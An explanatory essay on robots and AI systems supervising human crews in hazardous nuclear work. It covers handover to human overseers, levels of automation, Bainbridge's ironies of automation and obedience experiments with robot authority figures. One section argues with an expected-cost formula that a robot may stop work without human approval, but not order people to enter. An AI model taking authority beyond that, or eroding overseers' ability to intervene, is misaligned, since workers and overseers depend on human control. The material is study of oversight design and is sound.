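# Handover and oversight when robots supervise people in hazardous work

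## What supervisors and robots do in hazardous work

Nuclear and chemical sites use robots for work that would expose people to radiation, poisons or injury. People either drive these robots from a distance or set them a task and watch. A robot, or the AI system running one or more robots, could also assign work to people and other machines, monitor that work and order a stop. Such a system is a robot supervisor, and the person who monitors it and can overrule or replace it is the human overseer.

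When a robot supervises people in hazardous work, workers might obey it too readily or not readily enough, the person overseeing it might take too long to resume control, and it might be unclear who should answer for an injury. These problems all depend on what a supervisor on such a site does. Much of the job is giving permission, keeping time and stopping work, and only a small part is telling people how to use their tools.

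### A decontamination job

Decontamination is the removal of one or more hazardous substances from the material that carries them (Petereit, Beyerer and colleagues, *ROBDEKON*). The material may be soil, a pipe or a concrete wall. The German research centre ROBDEKON develops robots for this work. A later survey from the centre (Woock, Petereit and colleagues, *ROBDEKON*, 2022) describes decontamination in a nuclear power station under demolition. The crew first measures the contamination of all walls, floors and ceilings, then strips off the contaminated surface, usually by mechanical means, while trying to keep the volume of waste low.

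The first survey determines most of the later work because it gives the dose rate at each spot. Each worker has a dose budget, which is the radiation dose they may receive on the task. Dividing the budget by the dose rate gives the stay time. In an invented example, a worker with a budget of 0.5 millisieverts (the usual unit of dose to a person) may stay 15 minutes where the rate is 2 millisieverts an hour. If the cutter exposes a more radioactive layer after ten minutes and the rate doubles, the worker has already received a third of a millisievert, and the rest of the budget will last two and a half minutes instead of five. Somebody has to notice the change, recalculate the stay time, get the worker out, and then decide whether to send in a colleague who has enough budget left.

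Radiation protection also follows the principle that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable". Petereit and colleagues explain that the employer must therefore take every reasonable measure to reduce exposure, even when the dose is already under the limit. Protective suits further complicate the timing because they are exhausting to wear, so a worker may have to leave before the stay time runs out.

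Written procedures and permits assign these decisions to particular people. The Department of Energy's *Radiological Control* (2004), a standard for the American government's nuclear sites, recommends written procedures for hands-on work with radioactive material, approved by the radiological control organisation, which is responsible for radiation protection. The procedures should include hold points, steps at which the crew waits until that organisation has acted. A radiological work permit should be approved by both the supervisor responsible for the work or area and the radiological control supervisor. Before riskier jobs, the crew attends a briefing on the scope of the work, workplace conditions, hold points and the radiation or contamination levels that would void the permit. A permit can therefore become void during a job, and someone on site has to recognise when this happens. The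 current edition of the standard is *Radiological Control* (2017).

During the work, the radiological control group and line managers should compare the crew's collective dose with the earlier estimate and look for the cause of any difference. Westinghouse's *Nuclear Industry Standard Process*, a procedure for covering radiological jobs in the American nuclear industry, sets out a similar sequence: survey the area, verify the protective measures, track stay time, respond to unexpected conditions and, if necessary, stop the work. Staff also routinely check for contamination. At Sellafield, the large nuclear site in north-west England, they take hundreds of swabs a day by wiping surfaces with circular paper filters to monitor radiation levels, according to Sellafield Ltd's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*.

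A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with gloves fixed into its wall, through which a worker handles dangerous material. *Towards Cooperative Control of Humanoid Robots for Handling High-Consequence Materials in Gloveboxes* (Padir, Yanco and Platt, 2017) reports that the Savannah River Site in South Carolina has more than 3,500 gloveboxes, and that each glovebox activity there needs at least three workers: an operator, a radiological control inspector and a supervisor. The paper also explains that the operator is badly placed to judge the danger alone, because wearing gloves inside a second, thicker pair dulls the sense of touch, the gloves hide part of the work, and protective equipment narrows the field of view. Under the American standard, the inspector looks after the measurements and hold points, while the supervisor, who has approved the permit, must judge whether the work still matches it.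 In 2010 a technician at the site suffered a puncture wound at a glovebox, which let transuranic elements (those heavier than uranium, such as plutonium) into the body.

Stop-work authority is the right of any worker to halt, without penalty, a job they believe is unsafe. For radiological work, the Department of Energy gives this authority to radiological control technicians and their supervisors, to line supervisors, and to "any worker through their supervisor". They can stop work when controls are inadequate or not being applied, or when the crew has not satisfied a hold point. If the supervisor were a robot, a worker who followed this rule literally would have to ask the robot to halt a job it had ordered. A site that used a robot supervisor would need to give workers another way to stop work.

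### Control of a machine and authority over a crew

Teleoperation is direct control of a robot's movements by a person at a distance. Petereit and colleagues report that explosions interrupted the clean-up of the Bonfol landfill in Switzerland for a long time, and that operators afterwards ran the construction machines from a control station, using video and their direct view of the site. In supervisory control, a person instead sets goals for an automated machine, monitors it and steps in when needed. Woock and colleagues describe how one operator could supervise several excavators this way. A machine that met an unexpected situation would send the operator a request for help, and the operator might steer its individual joints or just indicate another place to dump the soil.

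Between full manual control and full automation lie many arrangements, and a level of automation is a grade on a scale of them. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their manipulators. It has ten levels:

- At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of turning it over to the computer to carry out.
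- At level 2 the computer helps by setting out the options. At level 3 it also suggests one. At level 4 it selects an action, which the person may or may not perform.
- At level 5 the computer carries out the action it has selected if the person approves.
- At level 6 it informs the person in time to stop the action, and otherwise goes ahead.
- From level 7 the computer does the whole job, and the person learns of it afterwards: always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if the computer selects the matter for reporting at level 9.
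- At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

The step from 5 to 6 matters most for oversight, because from level 6 on the computer can act without a person's explicit approval. But the scale is an awkward fit for a robot supervisor. A computer can move a mechanical arm by itself, but when it gives a worker an order, the worker may refuse it, misunderstand it or carry it out against his or her better judgement. Even at level 10, a robot supervisor with a human crew would depend on people to do the work.

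*Human Factors and Robotics* (Parsons and Kearsley, 1981), written for the US Army's human engineering laboratory, divides any industrial operation with robots into nine kinds of task and examines how people and machines might share each. One is supervision, which means managing the whole workforce of people and robots, including planning its work and handling emergencies. A foreman does this and may never touch a robot. Parsons and Kearsley warned against confusing supervision with supervisory control, which an operator exercises when setting goals for a mechanical arm, perhaps without having authority over anyone else in the room.

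Two specialists expected supervision to stay mostly human, while robots collected data on output and errors for management. Their paper lists supervision among the future uses of industrial robots, but only in the narrow sense of a robot monitoring itself or controlling other machines. The forecast was a judgement, and they noted that there were essentially no empirical studies of human factors in robotics at the time. The world then had about 10,000 industrial robots.

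A handover transfers authority over a job, along with the information needed to exercise it, from one supervisor to another. Parsons and Kearsley report Sheridan and Verplank's distinction between sharing control, when person and computer are both active at once, and trading it, when only one is active. A handover is a trade at the level of supervision. Taking over a mechanical arm requires knowing where the arm is and what it holds, while taking over a crew requires knowing who is inside, how much of each dose budget is left, which hold points remain and whether the permit is still valid.

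### Who directs whom in 2026

The swabbing trial at Sellafield, which Sellafield Ltd announced in February 2026, used teleoperation. Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, entered a restricted area, wiped a surface with a purpose-built tool and brought back a sample of blue chalk, which stood in for contamination. A controller captured the operator's hand movements, and software translated them into commands for the robot's arm. The single chalk sample shows that the wiping motion works at a distance, but it is weak evidence of how well such swabs would compare with the hundreds that staff take by hand.

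Spot has a longer history on the site. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* traces it from a three-day trial in 2021 to inspections of a highly radioactive area in 2023/24, and says the company will now move the robots into routine operation. Operators still give the robots their orders, but from further and further away. Sellafield Ltd reported that in 2025 they ran one from a room at a science park in Whitehaven, outside the nuclear site's boundary.

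Robots can change who has authority over a task. *Robotic arm retrofitted to old glovebox at Sellafield*, from World Nuclear News, describes a trial at two gloveboxes in which engineers operated a remote-controlled arm inside the box while the glovebox operators gave support and feedback. The operators knew the task best, but they now advised the engineers who controlled the arm.

Two projects at Oldbury, a former nuclear power station in the west of England, differ in how much the machine decides. The first involves sorting fuel element debris, the material that once housed the nuclear fuel. Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste* describes how workers now do this in full protective equipment, reaching over thick shielding walls with long gripping tools. In the trial, people still make every sorting decision, but a robotic arm copies the operator's hand movements,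 and the operator feels resistance when the arm grips something. Varun Kumar, a robotics engineer on the project, told Tomorrow's World Today that such arms could open the work to operators who cannot work in restrictive environments.

In the second project, Auto-SAS, a machine would make the decisions. Sorting mixed waste by hand is hazardous, so sites currently put all of it in a costly category, even when some of it is less radioactive. Auto-SAS is to use sensors to categorise each item and robotic manipulators to send it down the right disposal route, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste*. The authority, the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's older nuclear sites, has committed up to £9.5 million over four years. The developers have until August 2027 to deliver a working system in a setting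 without radioactive material, and PoliticsHome reports that the demonstration at Oldbury is due in early 2028. Auto-SAS would have no authority over workers, but its decisions could affect them indirectly, since people who handle the waste later may choose their precautions by the category on the container.

People also direct the machines at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station, where three reactors melted down in 2011. In June 2026 the operating company, TEPCO, began using three remote-controlled cranes to take fuel out of the No. 2 reactor's storage pool. *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026) reports that the workers had rehearsed with mock fuel assemblies of nearly the same shape and weight as real ones. In October the company put a robotic arm into the same reactor to clear obstructions and collect images and 3D data. The arm is remotely operated and extends to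 about 22 metres, according to The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026). Two earlier rounds with a simpler device had brought out about 0.9 grams of melted fuel, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*. Ida (2026), in *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*, puts the debris in the three reactors at 880 tons.

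Japan's government and TEPCO want to use more autonomous robots to decommission the Fukushima nuclear plant. They plan to set up a consortium by the end of 2026 on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots without a human operator, Kim (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*. The candidates are drones that survey buildings, robots that gather data and arms that cut and remove pipes. These would spare people from entering the buildings, but none would take over managing a crew.

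### Four functions a machine could take over

The 1981 forecast has held on these sites. It could fail gradually, because supervision consists of several functions and a machine could take them on one at a time. The table separates four of them, using the example of the worker at the wall whose dose rate has just doubled.

| Function | What the machine does | At the wall | What is left to the human supervisor |
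|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Collects data and recommends an action | Shows that two and a half minutes remain and recommends withdrawal | Decides and gives the order |
| Scheduling | Settles who does which task, where and when | Assigns the rest of the wall to a colleague with unused dose budget | Gives the order, and may change the plan |
| Instructing | Gives orders directly to workers during the job | Tells the worker over the headset to leave | Listens in, and may countermand |
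| Enforcing | Compels compliance or penalises refusal | Cuts the power to the tool, bars re-entry and logs any delay | May reverse the measure, if the system permits it |

The robots of 2026 contribute at most to advising, since people make the decisions, using the scans and readings the robots bring back. The functions do not have to arrive in the order of the table. Parsons and Kearsley describe factory interlocks, simple sensors that keep the jaws of a metal press open until a robot has withdrawn its hand. A similar interlock on a door or a cutting tool would enforce a rule on people without advising or instructing anyone. The difference between advising and instructing can also become mostly formal in practice. A supervisor with two and a half minutes to act, and no second source for the dose rate, will probably pass the machine's recommendation straight on to the worker.

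The functions also differ in what a person must do to take over when the machine fails. When an adviser fails, the human supervisor is already in charge and has lost a source of information. When a scheduler fails, someone has to work out where everyone is and how much of their dose limit each person has left, possibly while people are still inside. If the machine also enforces, the person taking over needs the means and the authority to release a locked door or restore power to a tool.

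## Theories of how people and machines divide authority

When a machine takes over part of a job, the work left to people also changes. Most theories of this change come from process plants, aircraft and cars, where a person watches a machine that controls equipment. A robot supervisor would direct people, so these theories need some adapting.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder instead of removing it. The argument has five premises:

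1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which means watching the automatic system and taking over when something abnormal happens.
2. Manual skill fades without use. A practised operator moves a plant to a new output with a few smooth actions. One who is out of practice overshoots, corrects, and cannot tell whether the plant or the correction is causing the trouble.
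3. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people build and keep it only by using it and seeing the results.
4. Good decisions depend on a current picture of the process, which takes time to form. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it.
5. Nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

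The person who takes over is therefore likely to be out of practice and poorly informed, just when the fault calls for more skill than usual. This problem worsens as faults become rarer, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley calls a later version of this argument the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information or be able to take over.

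Bainbridge drew the premises from earlier research, including studies of watchkeeping from around 1950, and ran no new experiment. The argument applies best to a machine that almost always works. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice at thinking about the process, so the second and third premises are much weaker.

Even an alert and practised operator supervising a computer has what Bainbridge called an impossible task. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see what the operator would base that assessment on.

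### When the automated job is supervision

If a robot supervisor tracks everyone's dose and assigns the work while a human overseer watches the robot, the skills at risk are a foreman's, such as judging whether the work still matches the permit and working out who can go in next. Bainbridge thought that scheduling and diagnosis need practice much as manual control does. The first overseers would probably be former supervisors relying on experience from their old jobs, which their successors would not have.

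The fourth premise looks the most serious for work at a contaminated wall. In the earlier example, the worker had two and a half minutes left when the dose rate doubled, far less time than process operators allowed themselves to get a feel for the plant. A second watcher would not help much. Bainbridge pointed out that if an operator only monitors and calls a supervisor when something looks wrong, the supervisor will be out of practice too. Compulsory logs are a weak remedy because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

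Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a robot supervisor might limit each worker's dose to 0.5 millisieverts by shortening shifts as the dose rate climbs. At 2 millisieverts an hour it sends in four workers an hour, at 4 it sends in eight, and at 8 it sends in sixteen. No worker exceeds the limit, so an overseer who watches only for breaches sees nothing wrong until the site runs out of people. Bainbridge recommended that the automatic system monitor unusual trends as well as limits, and that it fail obviously.

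Workers, unlike the pumps in a process plant, can notice things and report them to the overseer. But this helps only if they can reach the overseer without going through the robot, and if they keep using their own judgement. Bainbridge warned that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking. Sites send people into contaminated rooms because the work still needs hands and judgement that machines lack, so a robot supervisor that scripted every movement would lose much of the benefit of sending a crew.

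Bainbridge's practical advice carries over fairly well to robots that supervise people. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or at least train on a simulator. An overseer could likewise run the crew directly for part of each day. Bainbridge also recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Withdrawing a crew is often simple, though not when someone is halfway through sealing a container.

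### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

An account published in 2012, which grew out of European research on highly automated cars, distinguishes four things that people conflate in everyday talk of being "in charge". Ability is having the means, including enough time, to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do, both in exercising control and in changing who has it. Control is the influence that either actually exerts on events. Responsibility is both a duty that an organisation assigns beforehand and a basis for blame afterwards.

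The central rule is an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

On this account, nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to decide, or have authority over more than they can handle. The most extreme violation is a machine that does the whole task while a person keeps all the responsibility. The account also describes mismatches over who is in control. If the person thinks the machine is in control while its software registers the person as in control, neither steers. If both act as though they were in control, they may work against each other. In a car, the first mismatch is more dangerous because an unsteered car can crash.

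The account covers two parties, but hazardous work under a robot supervisor involves three. The robot's authority must not exceed its ability. A robot that measures dose accurately but cannot see that a worker's air hose has snagged should not have the authority to penalise the worker for a late exit. The account assigns a machine's share of responsibility to the people behind it, such as its developers. A responsibility gap arises when none of these people seems fairly answerable for a harm because the machine made the decision.

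Workers have the most direct control because they do the work, but they may still have less authority than their responsibility requires. For example, a worker might be held responsible for staying within the dose budget but need the robot's permission to leave the room.

The overseer's position is the most likely to break the rule. Formally, the overseer can overrule everything and is responsible for the result. But if it takes ten minutes to find out who is inside and how much of their dose limit remains, and the worker has only two and a half minutes, the overseer lacks the ability that this authority requires. A larger override button would not help, but the mismatch would shrink if the overseer had more time, a display that kept them up to date, or a smaller share of the responsibility.

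A third party also makes it easier for a handover to leave no one in control. The robot may hand the crew over and stop counting stay times while the overseer assumes that the count is still running and the workers wait for a call. The car researchers proposed an interlocked transition, in which the car gives up control only after clear signs that the driver has taken over, such as hands on the wheel and force on a pedal. If the driver does not respond, the car stops safely. On a work site, the robot would keep counting until the overseer had read back who was inside and how long each person could stay. The workers would also need to acknowledge the change, or they might keep obeying the robot.

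### Why a single level can mislead

A separate line of theory concerns how much of a decision to automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage. In their model, the designer evaluates each choice first by its effects on the people involved, such as their workload and awareness of the situation, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

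Two systems for deciding when to withdraw the worker at the wall could both sit at level 5 of the ten-level scale, where the computer needs a person's approval. In the first, a technician reads a hand-held meter and enters the dose rate, and the computer calculates the stay time and proposes ordering the worker out. In the second, fixed sensors measure the rate, software calculates the time, and the supervisor's screen shows only the word "withdraw" and a button.

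Both systems are at the same level, but approval is a much weaker safeguard in the second. If a sensor in the second system sticks at a low reading, the screen stays blank and there is nothing to approve. In the first, the technician with the meter might notice that the cutter has gone deeper while the reading has not changed. Grading the stages separately shows this difference, because the first system leaves gathering information to a person and the second automates it completely. In both systems a person carries out the last stage, since the worker has to walk out.

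Critics object that the work does not divide cleanly into stages, because people and machines in a team depend on one another. At the wall, the worker's position affects what the sensor measures, the depth of the cut changes the dose rate, and the best moment to leave depends on how close the worker is to finishing. Automating the measurement therefore changes the worker's job, perhaps by requiring pauses for a clean reading. Bainbridge had earlier made a related criticism of lists that assign each task to whichever does it better, person or machine. Such lists leave out how the two work together, and if people do not know which tasks the computer is handling, the confusion resembles that of a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

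Jamieson and Skraaning argue on empirical grounds that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. Responding to similar criticism from the engineer David Kaber, Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of the concerns about its use in design. Sheridan, who helped invent the levels, has conceded more. Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about automated cars, quote him as explaining that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

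That concession seems right for crews. The four stages are a good checklist for finding where a human check has disappeared unnoticed, as one did in the second system. But they are little help in designing the conversation between a robot, a worker and an overseer, which accounts for much of the difficulty.

### What written requirements let a robot do

Engineers who build a safety-critical system start from requirements, which are statements of what the system must do. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 of them from 14 sources, including American aviation and space standards, international robot standards and research papers. They sorted the requirements into six categories:

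- communication and decision support (100 requirements)
- team capabilities and authority (76)
- safety and risk mitigation (61)
- control and coordination (59)
- information sharing and awareness (56)
- team performance monitoring (9)

These contain 21 subcategories, and the paper marks each as human-led, robot-led, shared, or some combination. The table groups them by marking and totals the requirements in each group.

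| Who may lead | Subcategories | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Robot only | Making data available, showing system status, announcing mode changes, explaining recommendations, reporting the limits of a decision aid, entering a safe mode, monitoring human performance | 104 |
| Human only | Starting and restarting, configuring the robot, choosing the level of automation, limits and preparation for human users | 53 |
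| Human, or shared | Override and shutdown, showing the human's status | 16 |
| Human or robot | Basic system capabilities | 64 |
| Any of the three | Dividing responsibility, coordinating several agents, decision support, interface design, workspace, preserving a safe state, recovering from failure | 124 |

The robot-only group is the largest apart from the mixed one, but 77 of its 104 requirements are for the robot to inform people about itself or its recommendations. Another 18 deal with protective action, such as stopping or asking the operator to take control. Mavridou and colleagues equate robot-led functions with levels 7 to 10 of the old scale, which is a poor fit because a robot that announces a change of mode has no authority over anyone.

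None of the 21 subcategories covers a robot giving a person an order. A few requirements come close. One, from an American aviation standard, calls for the system to indicate whether a person or the machine is expected to perform an operation at a particular time. Another calls for an "autonomous teammate" to monitor what its human teammates do and how well they do it. Together, these would let a robot show who is expected to do each task and monitor the crew's work, but would not give it authority to make anyone comply. The paper is slightly inconsistent, since it marks the control and coordination category as not robot-led but marks two of its subcategories, dividing responsibility and coordinating several agents, as open to robot leadership.

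Five specialists reviewed the taxonomy: two academics, two people from large robotics companies and one from a space agency. Several doubted the assumption that the person controls the robot, and described cases of error, uncertainty or time pressure in which a robot must guide a person or temporarily override the person's actions. A worker running out of stay time would be such a case. The standards give designers little guidance on how the robot should word the order to leave, what happens if the worker refuses, or who may countermand the order.

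To test the categories, the researchers gathered 448 more requirements from 19 other sources in aerospace, emergency response, healthcare, manufacturing, defence and social robotics. Of these, 412 (92 per cent) fitted an existing subcategory. The other 36 fitted only a main category, and many concerned how a robot behaves socially. This is good evidence that the scheme covers the written requirements in those six fields, but they did not include nuclear work, and the same team chose the sources and sorted the requirements.

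The topics with the fewest requirements matter more for a handover. Only one of the 448 requirements dealt with recovering from failure, three with starting or restarting, four with override and shutdown, and none with a decision aid reporting its own limits. The researchers consider this a real gap in how engineers specify such teams. Individual sites may fill it with their own procedures, which the survey would have missed.

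### Who should have the last word

The override and shutdown requirements never leave the decision to the robot alone, in line with the common principle that the human must have final authority over the automation. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that whether this principle is correct depends on the context, and uses probability theory to defend letting a machine take authority on its own initiative in some cases.

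A simplified calculation, separate from theirs, shows how such a case can arise. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *q* the chance that the overseer responds to a genuine alarm in time, *L* the harm if nobody does, and *C* the cost of withdrawing a crew for nothing. Assume, generously, that the overseer always recognises a false alarm. Stopping the work at once has an expected avoidable cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting for the overseer has one of *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. The robot should therefore stop the work by itself when

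*p*(1 − *q*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If only one alarm in ten is genuine and missing a genuine one is 50 times as bad as a needless withdrawal, an immediate stop is better unless the overseer responds in time to more than 82 per cent of genuine alarms.

The same reasoning does not justify letting a robot order people to enter or stay. A mistaken withdrawal usually delays the work and perhaps adds some dose when workers re-enter, while a mistaken order to enter can injure someone. A robot supervisor could reasonably have broad authority to stop work but only limited authority to start it, with workers free to leave in either case.

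Theory alone can rule out some arrangements. If an overseer needs ten minutes to understand a situation but has only two and a half, it is incoherent to make that overseer solely responsible for the outcome. But *q*, the share of genuine alarms the overseer catches, has to be measured. Bainbridge's premises give reasons to expect *q* to fall as the robot becomes more reliable, but they don't establish whether a trained overseer would miss one genuine alarm in a hundred or one in three.

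## Experiments on people working under a robot or AI supervisor

Letting a robot stop the work by itself allows a quicker reaction, which helps only if the crew obeys the order to leave. But a worker who obeys every order will also obey one caused by a faulty sensor, including an order to enter a hazardous area. Researchers have studied both problems for more than twenty years, in laboratories and online. Their participants were mostly students and paid volunteers who renamed computer files, sorted parts, built Lego models or played Minecraft, in conditions very different from those in a contaminated building.

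### Obedience in tedious work

Researchers can't ethically put volunteers in danger to see whether they take orders, so they need a harmless task that people would still like to quit. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) had participants at the University of Manitoba change file endings from "jpg" to "png" in batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and finally 5,000, without telling them how many batches there would be. The experimenter, who was a person for some participants and a small humanoid robot for others, gave the instructions and urged participants to continue if they seemed reluctant. Under the person, 86 per cent kept going until the session ended at 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent under the robot.

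A 2016 Manitoba paper by Geiskkovitch and colleagues reports the same two percentages alongside results for other machines. In those results, 38 per cent of participants obeyed a disc-shaped robot and 50 per cent obeyed a machine that looked like a computer server. The exact match suggests that the two repeated percentages come from the 2013 data, so they should not count as a replication. An earlier report on the different machines covered only 32 people, too few to tell whether a robot's shape affects obedience.

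Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) set a similar task at SWPS University in Poland, with a humanoid robot called Pepper as the experimenter. The gap was much smaller, as 75 per cent of participants obeyed a person and 63 per cent obeyed the robot. A gap of that size would be hard to tell from chance even with 100 people in each group.

Output differed more than obedience between the human and robot supervisors. SWPS University reports that participants renamed an average of 355 files under the person and 224 under the robot, and took an average of 23 and 82 seconds per file. The 82 seconds cannot describe a typical participant, because 224 files at that pace would take more than five hours. A few extremely slow people probably raised the average, so the number of files is the better measure, and it was 37 per cent lower under the robot. On a site with dose budgets, a worker who obeys but works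 slowly spends longer in the radiation.

Practice at taking orders does not seem to make people as obedient to a robot as to a human. In experiments that Haring and colleagues published in 2019 and 2021, participants, including one group of military cadets, searched blurry radar images for hostile targets, and a human or robot coach urged them on when they wanted to stop. They continued for roughly 20 to 28 minutes on average with a human coach and for about ten with a robot.

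Supervision by a robot can also improve people's attention, at least briefly. The World Economic Forum's *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (2018) describes an experiment in which 58 young adults took the Stroop test, naming the colour of a word's letters while the word spells a different colour. People did better under a robot that had behaved unpleasantly than under a friendly one. The test takes minutes and requires alertness, whereas renaming files for an hour mostly requires patience, so the two results do not really conflict. Neither task resembles a shift in a protective suit, which requires both alertness and patience.

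### Electric shocks and arbitrary rules

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person, who was an actor. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated a shortened version in which a robot gave the orders to 20 people and a professor gave them to another 20. According to Science in Poland, such studies are now limited to ten shock buttons and a pretended maximum of 150 volts. In both groups, 90 per cent of participants continued to the last button. The British Psychological Society reports that 90 per cent also did so in an earlier Polish replication with a human experimenter.

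This is weaker evidence than it seems that robots and people have equal authority. A result of 18 out of 20 people in each group is compatible with a true difference of almost 20 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap like the one in the Polish file-renaming study. It does show that a robot can get most people to do something they believe is hurting someone, at least for the few minutes it takes to press ten buttons.

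*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 977 Americans saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth ten cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus before pressing the button. The change came after 12 seconds, so anyone who followed the rule lost at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and harmed nobody. Half the participants read that another online worker had chosen the rule, and the other half read that ChatGPT had.

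Among participants who believed the rule came from ChatGPT, 64.3 per cent followed it, compared with 63.9 per cent for the human rule. With so many participants, a true difference of more than about seven points is unlikely. Suri and colleagues also asked participants how close they felt to the rule-setter. Whether the rule-setter was a person or ChatGPT, those who felt closer expected more people to follow the rule and were more willing to follow it themselves when others did.

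| Task | What counted as obeying | Under a person | Under a robot or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming files (Cormier and colleagues) | Continuing to the end of the session | 86% | 46% |
| Renaming files (Maj and colleagues) | Continuing to the end of the task | 75% | 63% |
| Giving shocks (Grzyb and colleagues) | Pressing all ten buttons | 90% | 90% |
| Keeping coins (Suri and colleagues) | Waiting for the sign to change | 64% | 64% |

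How long people have to obey may explain much of the spread in the results. Waiting for a sign to change takes one decision and a few seconds, whereas someone who renames files for an hour has to keep deciding not to stop. A person in the room can also make stopping embarrassing in a way that a small robot perhaps cannot. If so, people would be more likely to obey a robot supervisor that orders them to leave once than one that has to keep them at a long, dull job. However, the studies also differ in country, robot and wording, and no experiment has varied only the length of the task.

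Many participants may also have been obeying the university rather than the robot or ChatGPT. In each case, a university had recruited them, and its researchers had put the robot in charge or announced that ChatGPT had written the rule. On a nuclear site, a robot would similarly have the employer's authority, and the employer could also discipline people, so laboratory figures might understate obedience there.

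Giving a robot more authority does not reliably make people follow it. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, lists several conflicting results. Sembroski and colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter. Saunderson and Nejat found that a robot was less persuasive when it controlled participants' rewards and penalties than when it acted as their equal. In a third study, by Hou and colleagues, each participant worked with both a person and a robot and was influenced more by whichever had authority. This third study most closely resembles a crew with a robot supervisor and a human overseer. Its result suggests that a site could make the shift in attention that a handover needs, from the robot to the overseer, by announcing who is in charge.

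McClurg also cites work by Jois and Wagner, in which people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered. If this holds at work, enforcing would be the hardest of the four supervisory functions to hand to a machine, because workers might accept its schedule and instructions but still refuse its penalties.

### Following a robot that has already failed

In 2016 Robinette and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on excessive trust, one of the few that simulated danger. A robot led volunteers through an unfamiliar building to a meeting room, making obvious mistakes on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing towards a back exit they had never used, although they could have left by the door they had come in by. All 26 followed the robot, including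 those who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier.

In smaller follow-up trials the robot behaved even worse. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not go back the way they had come.

The volunteers probably followed the robot partly because they knew they were in a study and trusted the researchers not to burn them. A contractor new to a nuclear site may similarly assume that nobody would have installed the robot unless it was safe to follow. The smoke also left people short of time and information, and the robot offered a ready answer. A crew that cannot sense radiation and has only one source for the dose rate would be in much the same position.

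People may defer to a robot even when nobody has told them it has authority. Agrawal and Williams posted a robot as a guard at a building exit, and about 60 per cent of the people it addressed obeyed it. According to McClurg, they complied more often when they saw the robot as more human-like.

So people might obey the same robot too little during an hour of boring work and too much in an emergency. The comparison is rough because the evacuation had no human guide to compare with the robot, and people might have followed a person who had made the same mistakes just as readily.

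### Orders that harm someone else

People give somewhat less weight to an unethical order when it comes from an AI. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, report four online experiments with 1,701 participants in total. In the first three, participants played a personnel officer who had to recommend a salary cut for a single parent earning $38,500. After they had given a first figure, their supervisor ordered a cut of $4,151, on the ground that single parents are absent more often. Participants then gave a final figure. Lanz and colleagues measured adherence as

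(final figure − first figure) ÷ (ordered figure − first figure)

so that 0 means ignoring the order and 1 means obeying it fully. Someone who began with a cut of $1,000 and ended at $1,756 would score 0.24.

| Experiment | Participants | Adherence to a human | Adherence to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Salary cut, written order | 491 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2. Salary cut, spoken order | 443 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
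| 3. Salary cut, two kinds of human supervisor | 447 | 0.42 (thoughtful and empathetic), 0.26 (limited in both) | 0.27 |
| 4. Bonus for another participant | 320 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

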